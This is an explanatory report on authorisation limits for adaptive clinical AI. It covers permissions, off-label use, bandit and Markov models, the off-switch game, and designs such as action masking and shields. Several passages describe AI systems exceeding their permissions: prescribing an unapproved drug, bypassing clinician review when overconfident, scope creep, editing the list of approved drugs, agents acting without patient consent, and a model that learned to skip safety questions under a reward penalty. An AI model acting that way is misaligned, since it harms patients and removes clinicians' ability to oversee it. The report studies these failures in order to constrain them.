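# Authorisation limits for adaptive clinical AI systems that choose treatments

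## What it means to authorise a clinical AI to treat

Some clinical AI systems choose or change a patient's drug, dose or device setting, rather than only reading scans or estimating risks. Such a system is adaptive if its treatment choices change with data, either because it adjusts to one patient under fixed rules or because the rules themselves change as results come in. Authorising an adaptive system means settling beforehand what it may do alone, what needs a clinician's agreement and what it may not do at all. This is difficult because its behaviour a year later may differ from the behaviour that people agreed to.

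Suppose a network of clinics uses an adaptive system to manage high blood pressure. Patients measure their blood pressure at home, and the system receives the readings along with laboratory results and the medication list. The clinics' medical committee has specified in writing that the system may use three drugs, A, B and C, one at a time, each within a set dose range, for adults who are not pregnant and whose kidneys work normally. When enrolling a patient, the doctor approves in advance any dose change within those ranges, but a clinician must agree each time the system starts or switches a drug. Doctors in the same clinics also prescribe a fourth drug, D, which is on the market for high blood pressure, and their patients' results enter the same records. After a year, the system's estimates rank D above A, B and C for many of the patients it manages, but nobody has authorised it to use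 D.

Some proposals come close to this, though so far only with synthetic patients. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Altitude, describes a system that learns to bring high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes under control as quickly as possible. For blood pressure, control means a reading below 130/80 on guideline-recommended drugs. The system's possible actions include starting a drug, changing its dose, and "operational" steps such as booking a visit. A supervisory layer would send risky or uncertain decisions to a clinician and let others go ahead. The system's reward is modelled on a US government payment scheme with explicit control targets, so the software would be rewarded for much the same results that the clinic is paid for.

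### Five permissions

A treatment needs several permissions, which come from different parties. A regulator authorises the drug or device for the market. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, written for the US Congress, that the FDA approves a drug together with its labelling and for a specific use, which covers the disease, the population and the way the drug is given.

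The prescriber's legal authority comes from a different source. The states regulate clinicians and pharmacies, and federal law restricts prescription drugs to use under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law". Software does not hold such a licence by default. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a federal bill, H.R. 238, that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber, and a pilot in Utah where an AI system already processes prescription renewals.

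Then someone has to decide that the drug suits this patient now. This decision is called clinician approval. A clinician can give it for one order or in advance for a class of orders, as the doctors in the example do for dose changes. The patient's consent is also separate. A patient may agree to take drug A without agreeing that software should choose it or learn from the result.

The last permission is for the AI itself. Where the law treats the software as a medical device, a regulator authorises it for an intended use, and the maker must generally apply again if a change affects that use, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Authorisation to recommend doses of A, B and C for a doctor to confirm would not cover starting D without being asked. The invented clinics go beyond current practice in this respect, since LaRocco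 and colleagues report that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service to date.

Off-label prescribing is a clear example of one permission missing while the others are in place. A doctor prescribes off label when a drug has market authorisation but its labelling doesn't cover the use. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives examples such as a chemotherapy used for a cancer it isn't approved to treat, a capsule drug given as an oral solution, and two tablets a day where the approved dose is one. Healthcare providers may generally do this when they judge it medically appropriate for their patient, even though the FDA has not determined that the drug is safe and effective for that use.

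Off-label prescribing is common, though its exact rate is unknown. Bodie collects three estimates of its share of prescriptions: 21% among US office-based doctors (Radley and colleagues, 2006), 12% in Canadian primary care (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) and 38% from an econometric model by Bradford and colleagues. Radley and colleagues found strong scientific support for only 27% of the off-label prescriptions they counted. In cancer care, much off-label use is settled practice. Of 451 uses that a national compendium accepted for 43 cancer drugs, 56% were off label, though this figure counts kinds of use, not prescriptions.

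The doctor's freedom depends on a licensed person's judgement about a particular patient. That judgement is missing when software starts a drug by itself, so the blood-pressure system should not have the same freedom. Gabapentin is a useful comparison with drug D. The FDA has approved it for epileptic seizures and for pain after shingles, and doctors also prescribe it for menopausal hot flashes.

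| Permission | Doctor prescribes gabapentin for hot flashes | System starts drug D unasked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market authorisation | Covers the drug, but not this use | Covers the drug and this use |
| Legal authority to prescribe | Present: the doctor's licence | Missing: no licence, and no doctor has ordered D |
| Approval for this patient | Present: the doctor's judgement | Missing |
| Patient's consent | Present, if the doctor has discussed it | Missing: the patient agreed to A, B or C |
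| Intended use of the AI | Does not arise | Missing: it covers A, B and C |

So a drug can be entirely on label and still be out of bounds for the system.

### Policy, approved set and adaptation

The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose a treatment from the information it has about a patient. For a 60-year-old on a medium dose of A, with an average blood pressure of 146/88 and normal laboratory results, the policy might select "raise A by one step". The approved set is the collection of treatments, doses and patients for which the system has permission to act. People write the approved set, but the policy may be learned from data, so it could choose a treatment that the approved set does not allow.

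The approved set also differs from a formulary, which is a written list of the drugs that clinicians may prescribe in a given setting. D can be on the clinics' formulary but outside the system's approved set, because the formulary is written for doctors. Conversely, the approved set can go beyond a drug's labelling. A committee might let the system use A at a dose that doctors know well but the labelling does not mention. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* sets a similar boundary by giving each level of autonomy a "clinical operating domain", the range of tasks to which the delegation applies.

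How far a policy can drift from the approved set depends on how the system adapts. A system that adjusts to one patient under fixed rules changes the treatment but not the policy. If a woman's blood pressure stays high for four weeks, the system raises her dose, and it would do the same next year for anyone with the same readings and history. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational text without legal force, calls a model "locked" if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. A locked model can still tailor treatment closely to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of drug choice for an irregular heartbeat, describes a possible system that would use new heart tracings, laboratory values and symptoms at every reassessment to reconsider whether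 to keep the drug, change the dose, switch drugs, stop treatment or move to a procedure. The review recommends that clinicians oversee any such system until prospective trials exist, partly because a policy learned from old records may reproduce past differences in access to treatment.

Periodic retraining changes the policy itself in steps. The maker might refit the model to the accumulated records every six months, test the new version and release it. Someone can then compare the versions and notice that D now ranks first, or that typical doses of B have risen.

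Learning during use removes that pause, because the software updates the policy as results arrive. The FDA calls this "continuous learning" in its guidance and separates it from changes that involve human review or decision. The guidance, whose current edition dates from August 2025, covers both under change plans, in which a regulator authorises in advance the changes a maker may make without a new application. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA had already noted that a learning algorithm may, after release, give a different output from the one the agency cleared for the same input. In the clinics, two patients with identical records could get different doses, one on Monday and the other on Friday, without anyone having decided to change the dose. Automatic updates can still be checked. In its glossary, the FDA says that makers typically carry out and validate continual learning through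 a defined process.

A system that learns during use can also choose a treatment partly to find out how well it works, which is called exploration. Suppose the records include many women over seventy who received treatment A and hardly any who received treatment B. A is the safer choice for the next such patient, but giving her B might reveal a better option for later patients. The glossary describes reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions, as a mixture of relying on past experience and making new choices. Applied to treatment plans for chronic disease, the method involves "a lot of trial and error", according to the glossary.

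Exploration with B stays within the approved drugs, but the patient may not have agreed to a choice made partly for the benefit of others. Exploration with D goes outside the approved drugs. Most research avoids both by learning from fixed records, because unsafe exploration is unacceptable, as Zhao (2026) puts it in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Singh and colleagues point out that a system can also gather information in a milder way, by scheduling a laboratory test or beginning home monitoring to inform its next decision before anyone changes a drug.

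### Advice, approval and autonomous action

Autonomy differs from adaptation, which is about how choices change, because it concerns what happens to a choice after the system makes it. A system giving advice recommends a higher dose of A, and the doctor decides whether to write the order. A system acting after approval prepares the order and carries it out once a clinician has accepted it. A system acts autonomously when its action takes effect before any clinician has reviewed that particular decision. This is true even with approval in advance, so the blood-pressure system acts autonomously when it moves a dose within the agreed range, although it has permission to do so.

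Published scales define "autonomous" differently, which causes confusion. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for describing AI in US medical procedure codes, calls software autonomous if it reaches clinically meaningful interpretations without a physician's involvement. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation, so for treatment the software only gives advice. Level III software starts managing the patient automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. Level II is harder to classify because the software must give a physician a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it begins, for instance through an alert. A doctor who reads the alert and lets the order proceed has reviewed it, but if the alert is still unread when the time runs out, the same software with the same settings has acted autonomously.

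*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, uses a much stricter standard, reserving "fully autonomous" for systems that carry out an entire clinical workflow with minimal oversight. It finds none that fully does so. A system that falls short of this standard can still act autonomously on a smaller scale, for example by setting doses on its own while only advising on everything else.

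Many designs mix the modes through escalation, in which the system hands a case to a human clinician instead of deciding it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on European data protection, describes such systems as partially automated, meaning that they make the medical decision but ask for human input in some cases. LaRocco and colleagues argue that proper safety conditions would considerably reduce a system's autonomy. They say a system that abstains whenever its confidence is low and exposes its reasoning for audit looks more like closely supervised decision support than an independent prescriber.

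A survey of 136 US prescribers suggests that few clinicians would accept AI prescribing without sign-off. Support was at or below 5% for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% when the patient was not medically complex and 14% when the patient was. The researchers recruited through email lists, so the percentages may not represent prescribers in general, but support was much higher for refills of low-risk drugs than for the other prescriptions.

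Institutions choose how much review an action needs, and they could reasonably decide this by type of action. Zhao proposes that a system should need more evidence behind it the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of a governance handbook for academic medical centres, sets a stricter rule for treatment. Software may route a message without individual approval, but every clinical order and every change to the medication list needs explicit approval. Under that rule, the invented system could not change even a dose by itself.

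### Ways to exceed permission

A system exceeds its permission when it acts outside the approved set or skips a review on which the permission depends. Harm is a separate matter. D may well lower blood pressure better than A, and the system would still have no permission to start it, while a poor choice between A and B breaks no limit. In the clinics, a breach could take these forms:

- The system uses an unlisted drug or device. It starts D, or it tells a patient to use a blood-pressure device that the committee never considered.
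- It uses a listed drug at a new dose, in a new combination or for a new purpose. It takes A above the highest dose, gives A and B together, or prescribes C for swollen ankles in someone whose blood pressure is normal. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the name of the drug is familiar.
- It treats a patient outside the agreed group. A woman becomes pregnant, the system's copy of her record is a day old, and it raises her dose as before. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lists action on stale data among the typical failures of systems that act for themselves, and no learning has to take place for it to happen.
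- It acts without the required review. It switches a patient from A to B overnight, before a clinician has agreed. The drug, the dose and the patient are all within the approved set.

Some breaches happen because a permission is vague. The same handbook chapter describes "scope creep", in which software authorised for one task takes on a related one that its instructions don't clearly exclude. In the chapter's example, an inbox system authorised only to route messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The blood-pressure clinics could have the same problem if their list named drug A without specifying whether a slow-release version counts.

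## How learning can lead a system beyond its approved treatments

A stale record or a vague instruction can cause a breach without any learning. The blood-pressure system, by contrast, ranks drug D first because its method of choosing treatments is working as intended. That method measures how much a treatment benefits patients but doesn't check whether it is authorised. Whether a patient then receives D depends on the controls the designers built around that method.

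### Treatment choice as a decision problem

The simplest formal description of treatment choice is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to play them to find out which pays best. "Contextual" means that the best choice can differ from case to case. *A Biologically Plausible Benchmark for Contextual Bandit Algorithms in Precision Oncology* (2019) describes the choice of a cancer drug in these terms. In a system that treats high blood pressure, for example, the state s is what the system knows about a patient, such as age, average blood pressure and kidney function. The system picks an action a, here a drug and a dose, and later receives a reward, say 1 if the patient's blood pressure is under control after two months and 0 if not. It uses data from many patients to estimate Q(s, a), the average reward when patients in state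 s receive treatment a, and its policy picks a treatment with a high estimate.

Let T be the set of all treatments in the records and L(s) the set approved in state s. For a pregnant woman, L(s) contains no drug, and the system can only escalate. Because L(s) is a subset of T, the highest value of Q over T is at least as high as the highest value over L(s), and the two are equal only if some approved treatment is at least as good as every other treatment. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, A controls blood pressure in 60% of cases, B in 55%, C in 50% and D in 75%. D is then the best action, but A is the best permitted one. If these figures are right, keeping to the limit lowers the control rate by 15 percentage points, and nothing in the reward offsets this loss, because the reward counts only controlled patients.

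A bandit treats each decision as a separate event. A Markov decision process adds time: an action also changes the patient's next state, and the system tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole course of treatment. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′)),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, a′ is the next action and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so s has to contain everything from the past that matters. Permissions can depend on the past too. If the committee allows at most two dose increases a month, the system can comply only if s includes a count of recent increases.

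The formula also allows D to influence treatment in a less obvious way. If the next actions a′ come from T instead of L(s′), the estimate for today's permitted drug includes future visits at which the system gives D. A low dose of B might rank first only because it prepares patients well for D. Blocking D only at the moment of prescribing would then leave patients with the preparatory dose of B but without D. The limit therefore has to apply inside the calculation as well as when an order goes out.

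### Exploring with the fourth drug

Suppose long experience has established that A controls 60% of patients, while the system has no information about D, an unapproved drug. A uniform prior represents this ignorance by treating every success rate for D from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Thompson sampling, a widely used rule for exploration, picks each treatment with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains. The software draws a success rate for D at random from the prior and gives D if the draw is higher than A's 60%, so the next patient has a 40% chance of receiving D.

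The records now include 10 patients whose doctors prescribed D themselves, and 8 of them reached control. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the rule for updating the estimate. The uniform prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1, and each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. The updated distribution has parameters 9 and 3. Its mean is 9/12, or 75%, and about 88% of its probability lies above 60%, so Thompson sampling now picks D about 88% of the time.

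This can happen without exploration. A system that always chooses the treatment with the highest average would not have chosen D at first, because the uniform prior has a mean of 50%, but after those ten records it would choose D every time. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides of an AI to retrain the reward model that ranks its recommendations, which could have a similar effect. Doctors who regularly replaced A with D could move D to the top of the list without meaning to authorise it.

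The oncology benchmark defends Thompson sampling on the ground that every treatment it picks has some chance of being the best, so no patient receives a treatment that is certainly inferior just to improve later decisions. This protects patients, but it doesn't keep the system within its approved treatments. An unapproved drug with few records has a very uncertain success rate, so it keeps some chance of being the best for a long time. Dividing patients into groups prolongs the uncertainty. *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials* (2018) describes a version with a separate bandit for every combination of patient characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 bandits, and each would need its own data on D.

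A designer might respond by subtracting 10 percentage points from the score of any treatment outside the approved set. D's estimate would fall from 75% to 65%, which is still above 60%, and Thompson sampling would still pick D about 69% of the time. In this one-step example, a penalty above 40 points would always be enough, because no drug can control more than 100% of patients. But over a course of treatment, if D gains 15 points every month and the penalty applies only once, at the switch, the total gain exceeds even a 100-point penalty after seven months. Zhao warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. A hard constraint removes D from the comparison, so the system cannot choose it however large its estimated gain.

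### Why the estimated gain may be wrong

D's apparent 15-point advantage could also come from how doctors choose drugs. They often choose for reasons connected with how the patient would do anyway, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Suppose A and D work equally well, and each controls 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. Doctors give A to equal numbers of mild and severe patients, so 60% of the patients on A reach control. They prefer D for mild cases, which make up seven eighths of the patients on D, so 75% of that group reach control. The records then show a 15-point advantage for D even though the drugs are equally effective. Collecting more records in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

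If the records include severity, the system can correct for this by comparing patients whose illness is similarly severe. But records often capture severity only in part. Zhao notes that in intensive care the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that are incompletely recorded, which is a problem for the AI Clinician and other systems that learned sepsis treatment from such records.

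Rarely used treatments cause a different error. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that where clear guidelines fix the treatment, nearly every patient of a given kind receives it, so the records hold no data on how those patients would have responded to anything else. A model will still estimate those responses by extending patterns from other patients. If doctors avoid D in people with weak kidneys, the estimate for such a person comes from people whose kidneys work normally. The data are missing because doctors expected harm, so extrapolation is particularly risky here. Even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment in a rare kind of patient. The 2025 framework recommends building such systems for decisions with few treatment options and no clear guideline, where doctors' choices have actually varied.

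Picking the drug with the highest estimate adds another error, because chance has probably pushed that estimate up. If 20 drugs all control exactly 60% of patients, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points (which takes roughly 100 patients per drug), the highest estimate will be about 9 points too high on average. With 4 drugs it will be about 5 points too high, and with 100 drugs more than 12. Smaller samples make the error larger. A drug that controls 60% of patients has about a one-in-six chance of 8 or more successes in 10 patients, so D's record is weak evidence even without confounding. Among 20 such drugs, the chance that at least one does this well is about 97%.

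Testing the winning drug on new records removes the selection error, because the luck doesn't repeat, but the confounding remains if the new records come from doctors who choose drugs in the same way. A high estimate for D is therefore a reason for the committee to look at D, perhaps in a trial, but it doesn't justify starting the drug.

### Deferring to a clinician

A system could propose a treatment and wait instead of acting on its estimate. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that aims to benefit a person does better by letting that person stop it. The machine has a possible action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or refuse it. In the clinics, the action would be a change of treatment, the human would be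 a reviewing clinician, and waiting would be an escalation.

The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

E is the average over the robot's uncertainty, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. If the human allows every beneficial action and refuses every harmful one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm. This holds even if the robot is highly confident, because the human would refuse only harmful actions.

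Suppose switching treatments gives the patient 15 units of benefit with probability 0.8 and does 20 units of harm otherwise. If the system switches at once, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8. If it defers to a perfect reviewer, who stops every harmful switch and approves every good one, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 15 = 12. If the reviewer stops every harmful switch but also refuses 10% of the good ones, it is 10.8. When the probability of benefit rises to 0.99, switching at once is better than deferring to this imperfect reviewer, with an expected benefit of 14.65 compared with about 13.4.

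| Probability of benefit | Act at once | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to a reviewer who refuses 10% of good switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 0.99 | 14.65 | 14.85 | About 13.4 |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error. Deferring is better when the expected harm the reviewer would stop is greater than the expected benefit the reviewer would wrongly refuse. When the probability of benefit is 0.8, the harm stopped is 4 and the benefit refused is 1.2. At 0.99, they are 0.2 and about 1.5. With these figures, acting becomes the better choice once the probability of benefit passes about 0.93.

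A system can therefore bypass review while doing what its designers asked, which was to help the patient. If the 0.99 is accurate, bypassing review helps on average. But 0.99 can also come from a confounded comparison, or from a drug that did best out of 20 by chance. If the true probability is still 0.8, a system that acts on 0.99 gets 8, whereas deferring would have given 10.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain will be of little use. They also found that encouraging deference reduces value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for medicine because it involves many choices.

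Some designs already use the system's uncertainty to decide which cases an expert reviews. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, 2026) presents a system that learns continuously. In tests on a simulator and on ovarian cancer records, it referred only a minority of cases to an expert. This saves clinicians' time, but accurate confidence estimates matter more when a system refers fewer cases.

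### Where the off-switch model falls short

In the game, the human's answer is the only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. A treatment system has another source, because it could start D and check the patient's blood pressure four weeks later.

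Waiting also has no penalty in the game, but in a clinic the patient stays on the old drug until somebody reads the message. At a probability of 0.8, deferring to a perfect reviewer is 4 units better than acting, so acting would be better if the delay harmed the patient by more than 4 units.

The original game also assumes that the human knows the action's value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, where it fails to run. New code gains 5 on version 2.0 and loses 5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.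 If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. Even though the user is perfectly rational, the pair's best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking her and ask only about new code, for an average of 1.75.

In a parallel clinical case, the system has a year of home readings, while the clinician sees a one-line alert but knows that the patient has started to fall at night. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed, which supports showing the clinician the full data. Partial measures are less reliable, because in some of their games, giving the human more information or opening a limited channel of communication makes the assistant defer less often.

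Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, challenges the theorem's assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain to update its probabilities correctly and reads the human's preferences without error. In Neth's example, an assistant may book a hotel whose value to the assistant's owner is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so misreading 2% of the owner's answers would remove the advantage of asking. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also rationally avoid asking, since the answer might mislead it. Neth adds that nothing in current designs such as the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so the theorem may not apply to them.

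The system's model of what the human cares about can also be wrong. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. A blood-pressure system that scores only the readings leaves out dizziness, cost and the number of tablets, so it would treat a doctor's refusal on any of those grounds as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a human who is only partly rational, and advises against building such systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

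A more basic problem for authorisation is that a refusal in the off-switch game counts as evidence that the action is bad for the human. The committee might refuse D because nobody has trained the staff to monitor it or asked the patients, even if D works well. A system that took every refusal as evidence against a treatment's benefit would draw the wrong conclusion about D, and a system certain of D's benefit would have no reason to ask. The off-switch game explains why uncertainty can make a system accept review, but it can't replace a limit that binds the system whatever its estimate of D's benefit, even when it is certain.

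### Closed menus and how they open

If the software can output only A, B and C within their dose ranges, it can't prescribe D, however highly it ranks D. Exploration, confounding and overconfidence then affect only the choice among approved treatments. This holds for a system whose list of treatments really is closed, and many treatment systems could work that way.

Limiting the system to approved treatments fails if it writes its orders as free text, because it can then name any drug. Making it choose orders from a list doesn't help much if it can still write free-text messages to patients. It could select drug A from the list and tell the patient in an accompanying note to take last year's leftover tablets of drug D, which isn't on the list.

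Tools can also widen the range of treatments available to a system. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026) presents ATHENA-R1, which uses a large set of biomedical tools to retrieve and analyse medical evidence, then recommends a treatment for the patient described but does not prescribe it. If someone connected a similar agent to an ordering tool that accepts everything in a hospital's drug catalogue, the agent could order any drug in that catalogue.

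Broadly worded permissions also leave gaps, since "optimise the patient's blood-pressure treatment" arguably covers D. Permissions organised by category can miss actions that fit none of the categories. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. The permissions covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically. Similarly, if a clinic requires sign-off for "new prescriptions", a system could restart an old one without sign-off.

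The system also has to be unable to change the list of approved treatments. If it can edit the file that holds the list, editing that file is one more action it can take. An automatic job that refreshes the list from the clinics' formulary would also add D, because D is on the formulary for doctors to prescribe.

Even a system that can only choose approved drugs may give them to patients outside the approved group. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on simulated refill requests, diagnostic work-ups and dose adjustments. Each question the model asked reduced its reward, and in the basic version only the final decision earned any. Average reward often rose while the model asked fewer questions, sometimes only one, and failed on rare high-risk cases. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty improved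 results in the diagnostic task. That task's test set had only two high-risk cases, and all the patients were simulated, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same problem could easily arise in clinics, though. Most patients aren't pregnant, so a system penalised for every question could learn to stop asking about pregnancy, and would then give an approved drug to a pregnant patient outside the approved group.

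There is some evidence that language-model agents, which often combine free text, tools and loosely worded instructions, sometimes complete tasks without the permissions they need. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient to get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. These are administrative tasks, not treatment decisions, but they require permissions, such as the patient's consent before the agent shares records. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 runs they broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 they lacked a permission they needed, most often the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it also followed the rules in only 52.5% of its runs.

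Users of general-purpose agents describe similar failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 cases in which an agent went beyond the scope of its task, 276 in which it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 52 in which it overstepped its role, for instance by making changes when the user wanted only advice. It counts only 81 cases in which an agent asked needlessly, although users may be less likely to mention those.

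OpenAI encountered this problem during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model showed unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access. OpenAI restored limited access after building new evaluations, adding monitoring of whole task runs and giving users more visibility and control.

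A BABA-Bench result suggests that many of these breaches happen because the model does not find the permitted route. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached the outcome and kept to the rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The first model still failed in about one run in twelve when given the route.

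## Designs that keep treatment choice within approved limits

The most direct way to keep a system from prescribing drug D is to remove D from its options, which designers call action masking. Before each choice, the software marks each treatment 1 if it is approved for the patient and 0 if it isn't, and the policy ranks only the treatments marked 1. For an adult with normal kidneys, A, B and C get a 1 and D gets a 0, so the system picks A even though it would rank D higher. For a pregnant patient, all four drugs get a 0, so the system has to escalate.

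Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used masks of this kind in a study of drug choice after a stroke. The software chose among six strategies, which combined antiplatelets, anticoagulants and statins in different ways and included a conservative option. Four rules removed strategies from the menu:

- A history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, ruled out antiplatelets without an anticoagulant.
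- A very low platelet count ruled out all antiplatelets.
- A brain haemorrhage or severe kidney failure ruled out anticoagulants.
- For 24 hours after clot-dissolving treatment, the mask removed both kinds of drug.

The rules were cumulative, so a patient with both atrial fibrillation and a brain haemorrhage could receive only the conservative option. If the rules excluded every option, the software defaulted to a conservative action.

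Rhee also wrote rules about drug allergies and about statins in liver disease, but neither worked because the stroke registry lacked the necessary columns. The learned policy broke a working rule in 6% of its choices, and the mask caught every case. A prescription that ignored an allergy would not be counted in that 6%, because the software could not detect it. Gaps in a single patient's record cause the same problem. If the blood-pressure system has no pregnancy status for a 35-year-old woman, the mask should treat her as outside the approved group and escalate.

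A mask also means the system doesn't have to learn by trial and error which treatments are permitted. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to treat permissibility, which is a fixed signal, like reward, which is a noisy one, in learning. The clinics may need hundreds of patients to estimate how well B works, but they can look at the list to check whether B is permitted.

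Masking guarantees that the chosen treatment is on the list, provided that the list and the patient's data are correct and nothing alters the order afterwards. It doesn't help with the choice among A, B and C. Suppose confounded records lead the system to rank C first for patients who would do better on A. If C controls blood pressure in 50% of them and A would control it in 60%, prescribing C instead of A to 1,000 such patients leaves 100 more with uncontrolled blood pressure, even though every prescription is authorised.

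### Checks before an order takes effect

A shield checks an action after the policy proposes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a runtime module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. For a menu of drugs, the shield may simply be a mask. For a dose on a continuous scale, it can use projection, which moves the proposed dose to the nearest permitted value. If the highest approved dose of A is 10 mg and the policy proposes 14 mg, projection produces an order for 10 mg. But the 14 mg proposal may result from a mistyped blood-pressure reading, so it could be safer to reject the proposal and alert a clinician. The system should also learn from the dose the patient received. Otherwise, if the patient improves on 10 mg, the software records a success for 14 mg.

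Checking the finished order also catches errors that arise after the policy's choice, for example when another program turns 5 mg into five tablets. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, describe a rule-based gate for a system that learns during use, which they tested on synthetic patients. The gate checks that the vital signs are plausible, the dose is within bounds, the new drug does not conflict with the patient's other drugs, and the data are good enough. If any check fails, the software switches to a conservative treatment.

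Rules like these can miss delayed harm. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a second dose may look harmless at first and cause dangerously low blood glucose later. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a shield for simulated diabetes patients that forecasts the glucose curve for each leading candidate action. It penalises any action whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. They prove that if the chance of the forecast overestimating glucose by more than this margin is at most α, then an action that passes the check has at least a 1 − α chance of keeping glucose at or above the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate forecasts, and an unannounced meal or acute stress can make them less accurate.

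Their software also applies the check less strictly than the proof assumes, because it makes a risky action less likely instead of ruling it out. If the policy would take a risky action 90% of the time and the shield subtracts 5 from the logarithm of that probability, the system still takes the action about 6% of the time after rescaling. The software also pauses the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made the shield overreact. Fixed rules had a different problem in the same simulator, where large insulin corrections could push glucose too low and trigger advice to eat, which raised it again.

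Some shields let the designer choose how much risk to accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates one that computes the risk of every action from a model of the environment, with thresholds such as 0.01 and 0.001. Such a threshold can limit harm, but it doesn't determine whether a treatment is approved. D might be less risky than A, and a shield based only on risk would then allow D even if D weren't approved.

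### Limits on average cost

Constrained decision processes build the limit into the goal of learning. The system looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward at step t, C is a cost, d is the limit on total expected cost and γ again gives later events less weight. Designers often use C for harms such as low blood glucose, but they could also use it for breaches of permission.

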